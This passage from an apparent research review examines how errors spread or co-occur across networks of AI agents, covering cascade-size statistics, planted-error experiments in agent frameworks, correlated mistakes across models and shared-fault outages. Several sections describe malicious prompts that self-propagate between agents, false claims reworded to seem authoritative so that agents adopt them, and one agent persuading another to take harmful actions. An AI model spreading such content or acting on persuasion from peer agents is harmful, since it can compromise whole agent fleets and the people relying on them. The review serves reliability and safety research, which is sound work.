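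At the service desk, long runs of errors were more common than if each step had gone wrong independently at the same average rate. A log-normal and a truncated power law both fitted the sizes better than a pure power law did. Song and Cai conclude that the tails are heavy but bounded.

They also tested a much simpler model, a two-state Markov chain. The agent is either right or wrong at each step, and its chance of switching depends only on its current state. An agent that has just been wrong is likely to be wrong again, but the probability of a run of errors still falls exponentially with its length. The Markov chain reproduced more of the clustering than independent errors did, so ordinary persistence explains part of the pattern without a critical point. For example, an agent that misreads a customer's order will often keep acting on the mistake until something corrects it.

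In a controlled puzzle, the largest avalanche grew from 7 to 490 as Song and Cai lengthened the task. Such growth is one sign of criticality, but it would also occur if an agent sometimes lost track and never recovered, because its error would last until the task ended. When each step of the puzzle depended on at least two earlier ones, a power law fit the growth of errors better than an exponential did in about two thirds of the runs. But the average advantage was less than one point on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, and a difference that small is very weak evidence.

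Natural stress predicted failure much less well than imposed stress did (0.616 against 0.979). At the service desk, task difficulty predicted failure about as well as natural stress did, and adding stress as a second predictor improved the prediction only slightly. Song and Cai reject a universal critical regime partly because of this result and partly because of the Markov chain.

They also found that agents often kept taking valid actions after their picture of the task had become wrong, which matters more for networks than the avalanche sizes do. On a benchmark of research questions, the gap between valid actions and an accurate picture of the task was largest when agents drew intermediate conclusions. Agents would typically pass these conclusions on to other agents, and a recipient that checked only whether a message was well formed would miss the error.

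### Cascade sizes on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has far more agents than any experiment. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, examined three weeks of posts by 90,704 agents. They counted posts that shared a phrase of two to five words as a cascade if at least two agents had used the phrase. A power law fitted to the sizes of the 10,323 cascades had an exponent of 2.57 above a size of 104. It fitted far better than an exponential and slightly better than a log-normal, but the data could not distinguish it from a truncated power law.

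This is good evidence that the tail is heavy, but it does little to show that anything spread, since two agents can use the same two-word phrase just because it is common in English. Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* follow a power law, so phrase frequencies might well give a heavy tail even if no agent copied another.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, measured the number of comments under each post. Comments at least come from agents responding to something. The data covered eight months and included about 4 million posts and 20 million comments. For posts with at least 100 comments, the power-law exponent was 2.22, the same as Venkatesh and Cui's for total effort. The tail looked like a clean power law in the launch phase, but a log-normal or a power law with a cutoff fitted better over the whole period.

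They also tested for critical branching by measuring the shape of discussions. In a critical branching process, the depth and width of a tree of n comments should both grow as n^0.5. On Moltbook, depth grew only as n^0.1 and width as n^1.1. Big discussions were wide and shallow because most agents replied to the original post or to comments near it. The heavy tail therefore seems to come from some posts being much more popular than others, not from long chains of replies. The shape test left out discussions with 100 or more comments, for which the records may be incomplete. These discussions make up 0.5% of posts but hold about 62% of the comments.

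De Marzo and colleagues also removed posts that spam bots had flooded with comments. These were fewer than 1% of posts but held about half of all stored comments. One malfunctioning agent could similarly distort a log of agent failures by repeating an error thousands of times.

*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) placed language-model agents on a grid and measured how fluctuations in their collective opinion scaled with grid size. One language model gave an exponent of 1.75, matching the Ising model, the standard theory of a magnet at its critical point. Two others gave 1.02 and 2.01. Further analysis ruled out Ising criticality, and the study attributes the match to coincidence.

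### The missing measurement

No published study seems to have measured the size distribution of failures across AI agents. Some studies record only whether the whole group failed. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), 77% of simulated bank runs ended in failure, but a yes-or-no outcome can't show whether failure sizes are heavy-tailed. *WolfSociety* (2026) varies both the number of agents and the share of harmful ones, which is a good way to test whether network size limits cascade size, but it studies the collapse of the whole population.

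Other studies have too few stages or agents for a large cascade to occur. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) counts how many of four stages went wrong in each failed run, and all four went wrong in 22% of those runs. The experiments on error adoption use few agents. For example, *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) uses chains of at most seven agents, and *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) has 12 full cascades per topology in groups of six.

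*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of malicious content that spreads between agents, provides the closest data. Among infected agents that had time to infect others, 43% infected no other agents, while the most infectious 20% caused 62% of further infections. Such unequal influence can produce a heavy tail even when the average branching ratio is well below 1, so there is some reason to expect one. But these figures measure how many agents each one infected directly, not the total size of an outbreak, and an attack designed to spread may behave differently from an unintentional error.

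The missing experiment would not be very difficult. An experimenter would give a large network of agents a job made of many small tasks with known answers, run it once and store every message. They would then plant one false figure in a randomly chosen agent's output, rerun only the agents whose inputs change, and count the outputs that turn from right to wrong. Repeating this from the same starting point would give thousands of separate cascades, and comparing each one with the original run would exclude mistakes that would have happened anyway. Planting a harmless rewording in the same way would show how many answers change just because models respond differently to different wording.

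Bessone and Plantec (2026), in *Emergent Macro-Criticality from Micro-Critical Agents*, measured cascade sizes among 256 simulated agents that were much simpler than language models. Each agent had a light and switched it on or off in response to its neighbours' lights. They turned on one light, watched the activity spread, and repeated this 200 times for each combination of settings. Cascade sizes came close to the critical pattern only in a narrow band of settings, between those where activity died out and those where it never stopped. Tuning each agent's internal network to its own critical point was not enough to put the group in that band.

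An experiment with language models could vary the strength of checking in the same way, moving the branching ratio m from well below 1 to well above it. If the tail is heavy only near m = 1, the agents behave like a branching process, and a heavy tail requires m to be tuned close to 1. If the tail is heavy at every m, unequal influence or uneven tasks are more likely causes. Bessone and Plantec left out cascades that were still going when the recording ended, which tends to remove the largest. The new experiment should keep these cascades and record the size each had reached as a minimum.

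Detecting a heavy tail would take few cascades. In a branching process with m = 0.9, the mean cascade size is 10 and about 1 cascade in 57 reaches 100 agents. If sizes fell off exponentially with the same mean, only about 1 in 34,000 would. So 1,000 planted errors would produce around 17 such cascades in the first case and almost certainly none in the second. Estimating the exponent requires more data. Getting 1,000 cascades of size 10 or more at m = 0.9 would take about 5,400 planted errors for each combination of topology and kind of task. With seven topologies and four kinds of task, that comes to about 150,000 errors, more than Venkatesh and Cui's 98,000 runs, although each error requires rerunning only the agents it affects. The networks would also need at least 1,000 agents to leave room for large cascades. Repeating the experiment with networks of different sizes would show whether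 the cutoff changes.

The records should also include each cascade's depth and width, for the test that De Marzo and colleagues used, and the branching ratio at each step, because errors may become more convincing as more agents repeat them. Experimenters could also do runs without planted errors and remove the links between agents in half of those runs. This would show which large failures happen even when agents can't influence one another.

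Venkatesh and Cui's logs might give a first answer without a new experiment. The logs link every claim to the ones it was built on, and the benchmarks come with correct answers. If Venkatesh and Cui released the logs, other researchers could mark the false claims, trace each one back to the first error, and count how many false claims descended from each error.

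## Experiments on how errors spread between AI agents

Nobody has published the sizes of failures in a large agent network, but several experiments have measured how errors spread from one agent to another, which is how such failures would grow. In some experiments a planted error reaches nearly every agent, while in others the agents remove more errors than they pass on. Much of this difference comes from what the experimenters plant and how much reason the agents have to trust it.

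### An error planted in six frameworks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie and colleagues planted an error in agent networks built with six popular software frameworks, including LangChain, AutoGen and MetaGPT. Each network had three or four agents, in roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer. They put the error, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the standing instructions of the agent that starts the work.

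An agent counts as having adopted a false claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion depends on it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it does not count. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end of every run, even where one agent's job was to review the others' work. In LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had adopted it, with a standard deviation of 22 points. The results would look like this if the error reached every agent in about four out of five runs and about half the agents in the rest.

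A branching process well above its critical point gives the same all-or-nothing pattern. But the experiment used at most four agents, so it could not have shown a heavy tail even if larger networks have one.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with an equation borrowed from the study of epidemics:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − Π (1 − β · sⱼ(t))]

Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i holds the error in round t, and the product runs over the agents j whose messages agent i reads. The spread rate β is the chance that one message from an agent with the error makes a reader adopt the error. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads messages from two agents with the error adopts it with probability 1 − 0.63² = 0.60.

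While few agents hold the error, it grows if

β · ρ(A) > δ

where A is the matrix of who reads whom and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If each of n agents reads all the others, the spectral radius is n − 1. Dividing the left side by δ gives a branching ratio, because an agent keeps the error for 1/δ rounds on average.

The estimates of β and δ come from running groups of five agents for five rounds, 20 times for each topology. The table adds the spectral radius, which can be calculated from each group's layout.

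| Who reads whom | Spread rate β | Recovery rate δ | Spectral radius | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (a hub and four workers) | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Mesh (everyone reads everyone) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some two-way links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0 to 1.7 | 82% |

In the mesh, β · ρ(A) is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, which is 59 times the recovery rate δ, so the group is far above the critical point. Even if every agent dropped the error after one round, the error would still grow at first, because δ would be 1, which is less than 1.48.

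The condition fails for the one-way chain. A chain has no loops, so all its eigenvalues are zero and the condition predicts no growth at any spread rate, yet 92% of the agents ended up with the planted item. The condition describes whether an error can keep growing over many rounds, but an error needs only four steps to reach every agent in a chain of five. With β = 0.92, it completes all four steps in a single pass 72% of the time. Many agent workflows are one-way pipelines, and a developer who relied on the condition would wrongly call them all safe. Xie and colleagues describe it as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

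The fitted values are also less reliable than the close match between curves and data suggests, because each fit uses two free parameters to match four data points. More importantly, these runs tracked the spread of a random, meaningless codeword, and an agent counted as infected if its output contained it. The agents had nothing to correct, so recovery rates near zero show only that they kept copying a harmless codeword.

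In the two frameworks with a star topology, LangGraph and CrewAI, an error planted in the hub reached every agent. An error planted in a worker reached only 10% of agents on average in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. One agent is 25% of a group of four, so even the worker that received the error often did not adopt it. The size of a failure in such a network would depend mainly on whether it started at the hub.

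### Trusted and untrusted errors

False claims with no authority behind them rarely spread through the same six frameworks. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues inserted a plainly worded false claim through ordinary application messages, with 60 runs for each combination of framework and task type. For most combinations, the claim appeared in the final result in fewer than 12% of runs, and often in none. The one large exception was MetaGPT on multi-step calculation problems, where the claim appeared in 47% of runs.

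When they reworded the claim to seem trustworthy, it reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks and in 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI. The spread rate therefore depends heavily on the error itself, so one value of β cannot describe a network. Developers train models to follow standing instructions, so the error placed there in the earlier experiment was more likely to spread than another agent's mistaken figure normally would be.

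Attackers can exploit the same trust with malicious prompts that each agent passes on to others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that agents which treat peer messages and stored notes as premises can turn one bad input into a problem for the whole system. Experiments with malicious prompts probably overstate how far accidental errors travel, because those prompts are designed to spread.

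However, an accidental error can still look trustworthy. If the finance agent gets a total wrong, the error reaches other agents in a neatly formatted report from the expected source. Neither the plain claim nor the reworded one matches this case well, and it may be the most common case in practice.

### Agents that correct one another

Jamshidi and colleagues, in *Hallucination Cascade*, followed errors that agents made on their own. They gave questions on ten topics, such as black holes and the Roman Empire, to 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. An automated system then split the answers into individual claims and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how far it departed from known facts. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first answer to 0.27 for the last.

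They also traced what happened to claims between one agent and the next:

| What the next agent did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected the error | 35% |
| Kept the error | 21% |
| Weakened the error | 19% |
| Deleted the claim | 11% |
| Made the error worse | 7% |
| Spoiled or removed a correct claim | 4% |
| Changed the claim in some other way | 2% |

Part of the improvement may come from the choice of models. The averages for each model exactly match the averages for each position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always answered first in the main runs and Llama 3 70B always answered last in the three-agent chains. The lower final score could therefore mean that Llama makes fewer unsupported claims. In a separate test of all six possible orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it answered first and 0.33 to 0.34 when it answered last. So reading other agents' answers did help, but the gain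 for the same model was only a little over half the gain in the main runs.

Extra readers mostly made the answers more cautious. The answers contained fewer unsupported claims, but factual accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%, partly because agents removed correct claims or made them wrong. Access to a source improved accuracy, and a single agent that could look up documents reached 81.5%.

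These shares allow a rough estimate of the branching ratio. Between 29% and 48% of the traced claims remained wrong after the next agent read them, depending on whether weakened errors count. In a chain, only one new agent reads each output, so the number of errors falls at each step. If three agents read each output and the same shares applied, the ratio would be between about 0.9 and 1.4. Agents that correct most of the errors they read could therefore still form a network near its critical point if enough of them read each output.

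Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, provide broader evidence that agents can correct each other's errors. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, covering tasks such as web research, financial analysis and software repair. They tested 260 configurations using nine models, and gave single agents and teams equal computing budgets. Teams whose members or coordinator checked the others' work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. The reduction was largest in financial analysis (31.4%), probably because numbers are easier to check than prose. Teams whose members worked separately, without cross-checking, made 4.6% more errors than single agents.

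More communication between agents did not always reduce errors. Numerical errors accumulated in 26.4% of cases for teams that combined a coordinator with direct messages between workers, compared with 21% to 24% for single agents. Kim and colleagues attribute the increase to rounding errors that agents passed along. The rate was 18.3% for teams with only a coordinator or only discussion between peers.

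Kim and colleagues' study is better known for reporting that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated ones 4.4 times. These figures estimate extra work from the amount of text in the logs. They are not failure rates, though they can look like strong evidence of cascades. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that n agents working separately can make a failure at most n times as likely, and the main teams had no more than four agents. Single agents also failed 53% of the tasks, so no team could have failed twice as often.

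The actual failure rates were much closer together. Teams of separate agents failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate, and the other three kinds of team failed 52% to 55%. The separate agents exchanged no messages, so errors could not have spread between them. A final step only joined their outputs, including any mistakes. After accounting for other features of the teams, Kim and colleagues found no significant direct link between their amplification measure and performance.

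Errors may also become harder to correct over time, because later work builds on them. Xie and colleagues tested this by correcting an error at step two, four or six of a project, and the number of contaminated rounds rose from 1.0 to 2.9 to 3.9. But that number includes the rounds before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if late corrections worked as well as early ones. A better test would count the false claims remaining a fixed number of steps after each correction.

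### Tipping points in larger populations

Experiments on three to five agents cannot show how an error behaves among thousands. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated larger populations by replacing live language models with tables of probabilities extracted from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. In each exchange, two linked agents each choose one of two words and succeed if they choose the same one. An agent remembers its last five exchanges, and the table gives the probability that it will choose each word for every possible memory.

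Populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents usually settled on one word. The researchers then took settled populations of 10,000 and made some agents use the other word permanently. They looked for the smallest share of these committed agents that switched the population to that word in at least half of 200 runs.

In a network where a few agents had far more links than the rest, the median tipping share was 2.6% when the committed agents were the hubs, 16% when they were chosen at random, and 35% when they were the least-connected agents. In a network where links were spread more evenly, the shares were 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4%, respectively.

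The number of links that the committed agents have appears to explain nearly all of this difference. Each link has two ends, one at each of the agents it connects. By the published distribution of links, the best-connected 2.6% of agents in the uneven network hold about 16% of all link ends. A random 16% of agents hold the same share, and the least-connected 35% hold about 17%. In the more even network, the committed agents hold about 13% of link ends at all three tipping points. The tipping point therefore seems to depend on the share of conversations that the committed agents take part in. An operator assessing a network's exposure should count the messages from a suspect group of agents, as well as the agents themselves.

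The tipping share differed greatly between models, which the medians don't show. With random placement, the median tipping share for Llama was at most 0.3% when its agents preferred the other word to the established one. For QwQ, it was 37% to 44% when its agents preferred the established word. In some conditions the population abandoned its word without any committed agents, and in others at least 95% of the population had to be committed agents before the word changed. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may behave differently.

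The tables of probabilities closely reproduced the behaviour of live models in this game, but the game leaves out most of what agents could do about an error. A simulated agent cannot open a database, ask where a claim came from or notice that another agent keeps repeating itself. Neither word is wrong, so the agents have no factual reason to prefer one. The committed agents also never change their choice, whereas an agent with a wrong figure might accept a correction. The tipping shares are therefore more relevant to conventions, such as which date format or file layout a group of agents uses, than to false claims that agents could check.

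Baumann and Starnini (2026) ran populations of 1,000 agents on a live model, the small open model Mistral 7B, in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. Each agent saw a short political post, learned how many of its contacts had shared it, and decided whether to share it too. It decided again whenever more of its contacts shared the post, but it could not undo a share. They tested four posts on three networks, with 100 runs for each of 12 starting fractions of agents who had shared the post.

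In the two denser networks, a post reached only a small part of the population when the starting share was below a tipping point, which ranged from 6% to 21% depending on the post and the network. Above that point, it spread to most of the agents. In the sparsest network, where agents had two contacts on average, three of the four posts spread gradually further as the starting share rose.

Baumann and Starnini also measured how a single agent responds, querying it 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts who had shared. The fraction of contacts needed to prompt sharing was lower for agents with more contacts, whereas Watts's model gives each agent a fixed fraction. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 6 or 7 of them had, or roughly 30%. An agent with 152 contacts needed 12 to 18, or roughly 10%. Hubs, the agents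 with the most contacts, were therefore easier to persuade than a fixed fraction would suggest, and they also reach the most other agents.

Repeated exposure adds to the effect. If f(m) is the chance that an agent shares when m of its contacts have, the chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m) = 1 − (1 − f(1)) · (1 − f(2)) · … · (1 − f(m))

An agent with a 20% chance of sharing a claim each time it decides has a 49% chance of having shared it after three decisions. The chance of accepting a claim could grow similarly in a network where an agent reconsiders its work after every new message, especially if the agent keeps no record of why it rejected the claim earlier.

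Simulations that drew each decision from the measured probabilities closely matched the populations of live agents. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts did much worse, missing the final share of agents by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points in the network with hubs. This was an easy test for the simulations, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurements covered everything they could react to. Working agents see long and varied messages, and a developer would have to find out which of their features matter.

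One case came close to the conditions for a heavy tail. In the sparsest network, an agent with three contacts shared a post about gun rights with probability 0.82 after one contact had shared it, compared with at most 0.23 for the other posts. Baumann and Starnini found that the gun post nearly met Watts's cascade condition in this network, which means its branching ratio was slightly below 1. Starting from 1.6% of the agents, the post reached about 73% of them.

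If a single agent had started each of those cascades, their sizes might well have followed a power law with a cutoff. The experiment could not show this, because every run began with a fixed share of the population and the published results are averages over runs. Anyone could use the measured probabilities to simulate thousands of cascades from single agents without querying the model again. The method should also work for errors. An experimenter could put a false figure in m of an agent's k inputs, record how often the agent uses it, and repeat this for agents that can check the figure and agents that cannot.

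## Large failures without spread: many agents on one model

A common-cause failure can stop a thousand AI agents at once if they all run on the same language model, share a prompt template or call the same cloud service. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this monoculture collapse and list it separately from failures that cascade between agents. The size of a failure is therefore weak evidence of whether it spread between agents.

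Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents once a day, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents fail on a typical day, and 100 almost never do. Now suppose half of each agent's failures come from a shared fault, such as a bad model update, that stops all 1,000 agents on one day in 200. On other days, each agent fails independently about 0.5% of the time, so the average is still 10 failures a day.

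| | Independent failures | With a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number failing | 10 | 10 |
| Median number failing | 10 | 5 |
| Chance that 100 or more fail | 1 in 10^64 | 1 in 200 |
| Chance that three particular agents all fail | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 |
| Average number failing on the worst 1% of days | 19 | about 500 |

The shared fault makes backups much less useful. If the company gave every task to three agents, it might expect all three to fail on the same day once in a million days, but this would happen about 5,000 times as often. The fault is also easy to miss. There is a 37% chance that 200 days of records contain no total failure, in which case the company would estimate each agent's failure rate at 0.5%, half its true value.

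In this example, failure sizes fall into two groups, around 5 and at 1,000, much as they do in a branching process well above its critical point. Shared faults can also produce a heavy tail when they differ in reach, from a broken tool that stops 3 agents to a model outage that stops 900, just as failures of agents that differ in popularity can.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

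Copies of one model don't always give the same answer, because language models choose their words partly at random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates this random part from the error that copies share, using rough numerical estimates from 15 small models. The errors of two copies were practically uncorrelated once the average error for each question and run was subtracted. Asking more copies would average out the random part but not the shared error.

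The shared errors were also similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.83 between pairs of models, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. According to the study, similar training text, features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key could each cause this. The first two would also affect agents in real use, but where the answer key was wrong, the models may have been right.

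*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many more models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking understates the agreement to expect, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

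They also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants were probably poor matches for the job. But an applicant whom the models wrongly ranked low could also have been rejected by all 20 employers, even though the employers never communicated.

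*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Correlations between pairs of agents don't determine how often all the agents fail together. Suppose three agents each fail half the time, and any two fail independently. All three fail together a quarter of the time if the number of failures is always odd, but never if it is always even.

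Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore counted joint failures directly. All 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 open-ended maths problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few mistakes in the answer key would matter, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval (3.0%) is above the prediction. Chen's explanation, like the worked example, is that every model gets some problems wrong and errors on the rest are independent.

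Multiple-choice tests can hide these joint failures, because with enough models at least one is likely to guess correctly. Chen tested models on 79 science questions and found no questions that all the models got wrong in multiple-choice form, but 10 that they all got wrong when they had to write their own answers. Most agents' work is more like writing an answer than choosing one. However, Chen counted a question as a joint failure even if the models gave different wrong answers, and such disagreement would at least warn an operator.

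### Whether mixing models helps

Mixing models works well against faults that are independent across models. Suppose the company in the worked example moved 500 agents to a second model, with a shared fault as frequent as the first model's but independent of it. All 1,000 agents would then fail on one day in 40,000 instead of one in 200, but half of them would fail on about one day in 100.

Mistakes in judgment overlap too much for such a large gain. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim at a rate of

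p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and his co-authors measured acceptance with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of probe, joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the gain was small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and one of 0.26 to 8.2%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower it to 4.2%. A more accurate checker may therefore be better than a less accurate one from another model family.

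Shared errors also help failures spread, because a checker tends to miss the mistakes it would have made itself. With a correlation of 0.36, the checker accepts 49% of the false claims that the first model accepted, but only 20% of false claims overall. Suppose again that three agents use each output and a wrong input misleads each of them 60% of the time. The branching ratio is then 3 × 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.88, compared with a ratio of 0.36 if the checker's errors were independent. Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from a single model. If that correlation applied here, the checker would miss 84% of the errors and the ratio would be 1.5. These figures come from different tasks, so the calculation is only illustrative, but it suggests that agents that check their own model's work could push a network past its critical point.

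The number of providers is a poor guide to how independent the models' errors are. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two had no publicly stated connection.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose comparing the models' writing instead. If a compression program shrinks two answers much more together than separately, the answers share patterns. Their score subtracts the result for shuffled versions of the same text to remove the effects of length and letter frequencies. Across 38 models, pairs that wrote more differently were somewhat less likely to share wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen for these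 differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Only some of the avoided errors became correct answers. In the rest, no answer had a majority, which an agent could treat as a reason to ask a person.

Voting can also make results worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weaker models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy by outvoting stronger ones. When Chen combined models of similar accuracy, mixed groups of three beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

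### Why a larger fleet does not dilute a shared risk

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give a mathematical account of shared faults and of spread. Both work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names. In their model of common exposure, the harm that agent k causes is

L_k = a_k · J + ξ_k

J is a common shock that equals M with probability p and zero otherwise. The agent's exposure to the shock is a_k, which averages 1 across the fleet. The last term, ξ_k, is the harm from the agent's own mistakes. It is independent between agents and has mean μ and finite variance.

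Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. If the worst cases are a fraction w of all cases, and p is no larger than w, the expected shortfall per agent in a very large fleet is

M · p / w + μ

In their example, M = 1, p = 0.03, w = 0.05 and μ = 0.15. The shock occurs in 3 of every 5 of the worst cases, so the expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, compared with an average harm of 0.18. Adding agents averages out their separate mistakes, but each new agent is exposed to the same shock. In the worked example, going from 1,000 to 100,000 agents would cut the share of agents failing on the worst 1% of days from 1.9% to 1.1% if failures were independent. With the shared fault, that share would stay at about half.

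The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the shock hits every agent, and models of bank loans have long had the same property. The practical question is how often such shocks happen. Nagaraj and Lee say that all their numerical parameters are illustrative, and that an operator may have seen one fleet-wide event or none. They conclude that operators can remove the shared risk by reducing exposure, for instance by giving an update to a few agents first, but not by monitoring.

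The contagion threshold depends on links because it concerns spread. It is the critical point of a branching process with branching ratio cq, where c is the average number of links per agent and q is the chance that a fault crosses a link. At a ratio of 2, a large outbreak reaches 80% of the fleet. Splitting the fleet into four isolated groups limits the outbreak to 20%, because it can't leave the group where it started. Isolation gives no protection against a shared fault, which starts in all four groups at once.

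They then add a second route, in which one agent persuades another to take a harmful action without exploiting any technical weakness. If the technical route contributes 0.8 to the branching ratio and persuasion contributes 0.4, the total is 1.2 and a large outbreak reaches 31% of the fleet, though neither route alone could cause one. The two contributions add up only if a persuaded agent can pass the problem on by both routes. Otherwise, a large outbreak is possible only if the larger contribution exceeds 1.

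Agents with nothing in common can also get worse together if they imitate one another more under stress. Suppose each agent's harm is its own harm without imitation plus a fraction λ of its peers' average harm. If the average without imitation is μ, the fleet's average is μ/(1 − λ). With μ = 0.15, that average is 0.17 when λ is 0.1 and 0.38 when λ is 0.6. Running every agent on a different model would not prevent this. Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ under stress a conjecture, since no experiment has tested it.

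### An outage with both kinds of failure

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing infrastructure, had an outage in Virginia on the night of 19 October 2025. The outage began with a common cause and continued through knock-on failures. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of an automated program were updating the network address of DynamoDB, a database that many other services use. One copy was running late and overwrote new settings with old ones. The other then deleted the old settings because they were out of date, which left DynamoDB without an address.

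| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB loses its address, and all systems trying to connect through it fail |
| 11:48 pm to 2:24 am | Physical servers gradually lose their registration with the system that manages new virtual servers |
| 2:25 am | Engineers restore the address, but the rush to re-register overloads that system |
| 5:28 am | All servers are registered again, leaving a backlog of network settings |
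| From 5:30 am | Health checks fail because new servers lack network settings, and working equipment goes out of service |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic failover, which ends the connection errors |

The failures at 11:48 pm had a common cause. Each affected service needed DynamoDB, so cutting the connections between the services would not have saved them. That cause was gone by 2:25 am, but the outage lasted another 12 hours. Re-registering the servers took so long that requests expired and went back into the queue, which kept the system overloaded until engineers limited incoming work and restarted machines. Later, health checks meant to remove broken equipment also removed healthy equipment, and in that case cutting a connection did help.

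An AWS service that issues temporary login credentials failed twice, first because of DynamoDB and again from 8:31 am because of the failing health checks. A count of broken services alone would not distinguish the two causes.

In a more recent case, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, described as unusual. An operator that had spread its agents across all three providers could have lost access to all of them. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, an outage at its Memphis computing centre. SpaceXAI said the Memphis outage affected some companies that use the centre, but public information has not confirmed a common cause. The overlap could also be a coincidence,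 or users leaving one failed service could have overloaded another.

### Telling a shared fault from spread

Nagaraj and Lee point out that a hidden common factor and true contagion can produce the same daily failure totals. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know when each agent failed, which model and tools it was using, and whose output it had read.

Timing gives a first clue to whether a failure spread between agents or came from a shared fault. A shared fault can stop distant agents within the same second, while a spreading error needs time to pass through each agent in between. But a shared fault can also appear gradually, as when the AWS servers lost their registrations one by one. Agents that misread a date format in the same way would also fail at different times if they first met such a date on different days.

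The order of failures is more informative if the investigator accounts for chance. If errors spread, agents should fail after reading a failed agent's output. But if 30% of agents fail independently and each reads five others, 83% of the failed agents will have at least one failed source anyway. Among agents using the same model for similar work, the investigator can compare the failure rate of those that read a bad output with the rate of those that didn't. If the rates are the same, the links between agents probably contributed little to the failures.

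An operator can also keep a few groups of agents disconnected while they do the same work on the same model. If these groups fail as often as the connected ones, cutting links would not have helped. The groups must not share a database or message queue, because errors could spread through those too.

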